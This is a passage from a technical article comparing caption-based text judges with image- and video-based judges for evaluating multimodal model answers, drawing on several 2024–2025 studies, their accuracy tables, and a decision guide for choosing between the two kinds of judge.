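The judge had higher precision with the screenshot, meaning a larger share of the attempts it called successful really were, and higher recall with the text, meaning it recognised a larger share of the real successes. Giving it both was no better than giving it one. But the text comes from the page's own code, so it is more exact than a caption.

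Lù and colleagues also compared two versions of an older GPT-4o judge, one given a screenshot and the other a caption of it. Their overall precision was almost identical, at 67.6% and 67.7%. But the judge with the screenshot was more precise on tasks that depend on how things look, such as buying the television with the widest bezel (61.2% to 56.0%), and the judge with the caption was more precise on a set of complex office tasks (66.7% to 59.3%).

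That judge comes from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In their tests, GPT-4 with captions agreed with the official results on 82.1% of web tasks, and GPT-4V with screenshots agreed on 80.6%. On Android phone tasks, the figures were 89.8% and 90.6%. The captioner was a small open model, fine-tuned on 1,263 corrected descriptions and given an OCR transcript. When the same model, without that fine-tuning, judged the screenshots, its agreement was 68.0% on web tasks and 70.2% on Android tasks. A weak vision model can evidently be more useful as a captioner than as a judge. Pan and colleagues kept the user's instruction from the captioner because showing it made the captioner describe relevant page elements that weren't there.

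In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4V picked the better answer in 87.8% of pairs without ties when given a detailed description instead of the image, compared with 77.3% when given the image. But it scored 86.8% with neither, and the runs without images used only a tenth of the data. That sample was probably easier, so the 10-point lead is weak evidence that the description helped. When GPT-4V rated single answers, the description raised its correlation with human scores from 0.30 to 0.44, compared with 0.49 with the image on the full set. The description lowered the correlation for the three text-only models tested.

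Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoJudge*, compared text judges, which read detailed descriptions of videos, with judges that received the frames. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the descriptions and was also one of the video judges. The first two columns of figures give rank correlations with the intended ratings of answers, and the last shows how reliably a judge scored the correct answer above a wrong one on long videos, with 1 as the maximum:

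| Judge | Input | LLaVA-Video | VideoChatGPT | Long videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | description | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | description | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | description | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | frames | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | frames | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | frames | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the video. The largest model's results fit this conclusion, since it judged better from the frames than any text judge did from descriptions. The results for the small models are mixed. On long videos, all three text judges in the table beat the 3- and 7-billion-parameter video judges. Similarly, captions helped models answer questions about long videos in CapMem.

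The text judges also didn't improve with size, while the video judges did. One likely reason is that the descriptions left out details that even a larger judge couldn't recover. But the two groups are different models, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the missing frames.

### Captions as training material

A caption can be useful for training a judge even if the finished judge sees images. In *MSRL*, Wang and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model in stages:

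1. The model learns to judge from 400,000 text-only preference pairs, after a warm-up on 40,000 examples with written explanations.
2. It practises on about 20,000 pairs in which GPT-5's captions replace the images or videos.
3. It then receives the images and learns to reproduce the captions and its own best caption-based explanations, a step called distillation.
4. It trains on about 20,000 pairs with the images or videos.

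The finished judge scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench. The same base model scored 66.6% after ordinary training on the multimodal pairs alone. Removing one part at a time shows what contributed to the gain:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75.9% |
| Without the text stage | 68.8% |
| Without the caption pairs | 74.3% |
| Without distillation | 73.4% |
| Without the final image stage | 72.6% |

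Most of the benefit came from text unrelated to images. The caption pairs added 1.6 points, which could be due to chance on a benchmark of 1,247 pairs, and distillation added 2.5. Without the final stage, the model was never trained on a human preference label paired with an image, but it scored 6 points higher than the ordinary judge.

Lossy captions can work in training because a missing detail affects only some of the examples. If a caption omits the number of cups in an image, the label for that pair may be noise, but the model can still learn how to compare claims with evidence from thousands of other pairs. When the model is used for scoring, the same omission may determine the verdict.

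In this case, the captions also worked well in place of the images at scoring time. When Wang and colleagues replaced the images in VL-RewardBench with GPT-5's captions, the model scored between 73.8% and 75.5% after the caption stage, depending on how much plain text they mixed into the training. The version without the final image stage scored 72.6% when given the images. GPT-5 is much better at perception than an 8-billion-parameter model, so its captions may have included details that the smaller model would have missed in the images.

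### Leaving the image out when a reference exists

In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose a text judge for a different reason. They write that judging purely in text "avoids biases from visual content and the limitations of VLM performance". They trained a vision-language model to answer from a low-resolution image and request the full-resolution version when necessary. A language model compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it 0 or 1.

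The argument is sound when the reference is complete. If the reference gives the number of cups as three, an image judge can only confirm this or miscount. With this kind of reward and full-resolution images, the model's score rose from 61.6 to 67.5 on MMVet, a test with open-ended questions, and from 68.2 to 71.2 on MathVista. The experiment shows that the text judge worked, but it didn't include an image judge for comparison.

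### Choosing between them

The earlier accuracy formula for text judges, $c + mp$, has a counterpart for image judges. Suppose two answers differ on one visual detail. Let $u$ be the chance that the judge bases its verdict on what it sees, $a$ its accuracy when it does, and $h$ its accuracy when it just picks the more informative answer. Its overall accuracy is

$$ua + (1-u)h$$

As an illustration, take $a = 0.95$ and suppose that the wrong answer is usually the more informative one, so $h = 0.3$. In the earlier example, a text judge that was also right 30% of the time on omitted details had an accuracy of 0.69. The image judge is more accurate than this only if it uses the image more than 60% of the time ($u > 0.6$). That threshold assumes the text judge always uses its description. If it does so only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 48%.

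The evidence supports different choices in different situations:

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer covers everything in dispute | Text judge with the reference | The image adds cost and a chance of misperception |
| Answers about a photograph differ on position, material or another detail that captions often omit | Image judge that writes observations or corrects the answers first | The caption probably lacks the deciding fact |
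| The only affordable image judge has weak vision, but a strong captioner is available | Text judge | The captioner may see details that the image judge would miss |
| The source is a long video, or a web page with its exact text available | Text judge, unless a strong image judge is affordable | Text is easier to search |
| Many answers share one image and the budget is tight | Text judge, with an image judge for pairs that depend on an omitted detail | One description serves most of the pairs |

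A developer who isn't sure which row applies can run both judges on a few hundred pairs and have people settle the disagreements. The sample should include many pairs in which the wrong answer is more detailed, because otherwise an image judge could score well without using the image.
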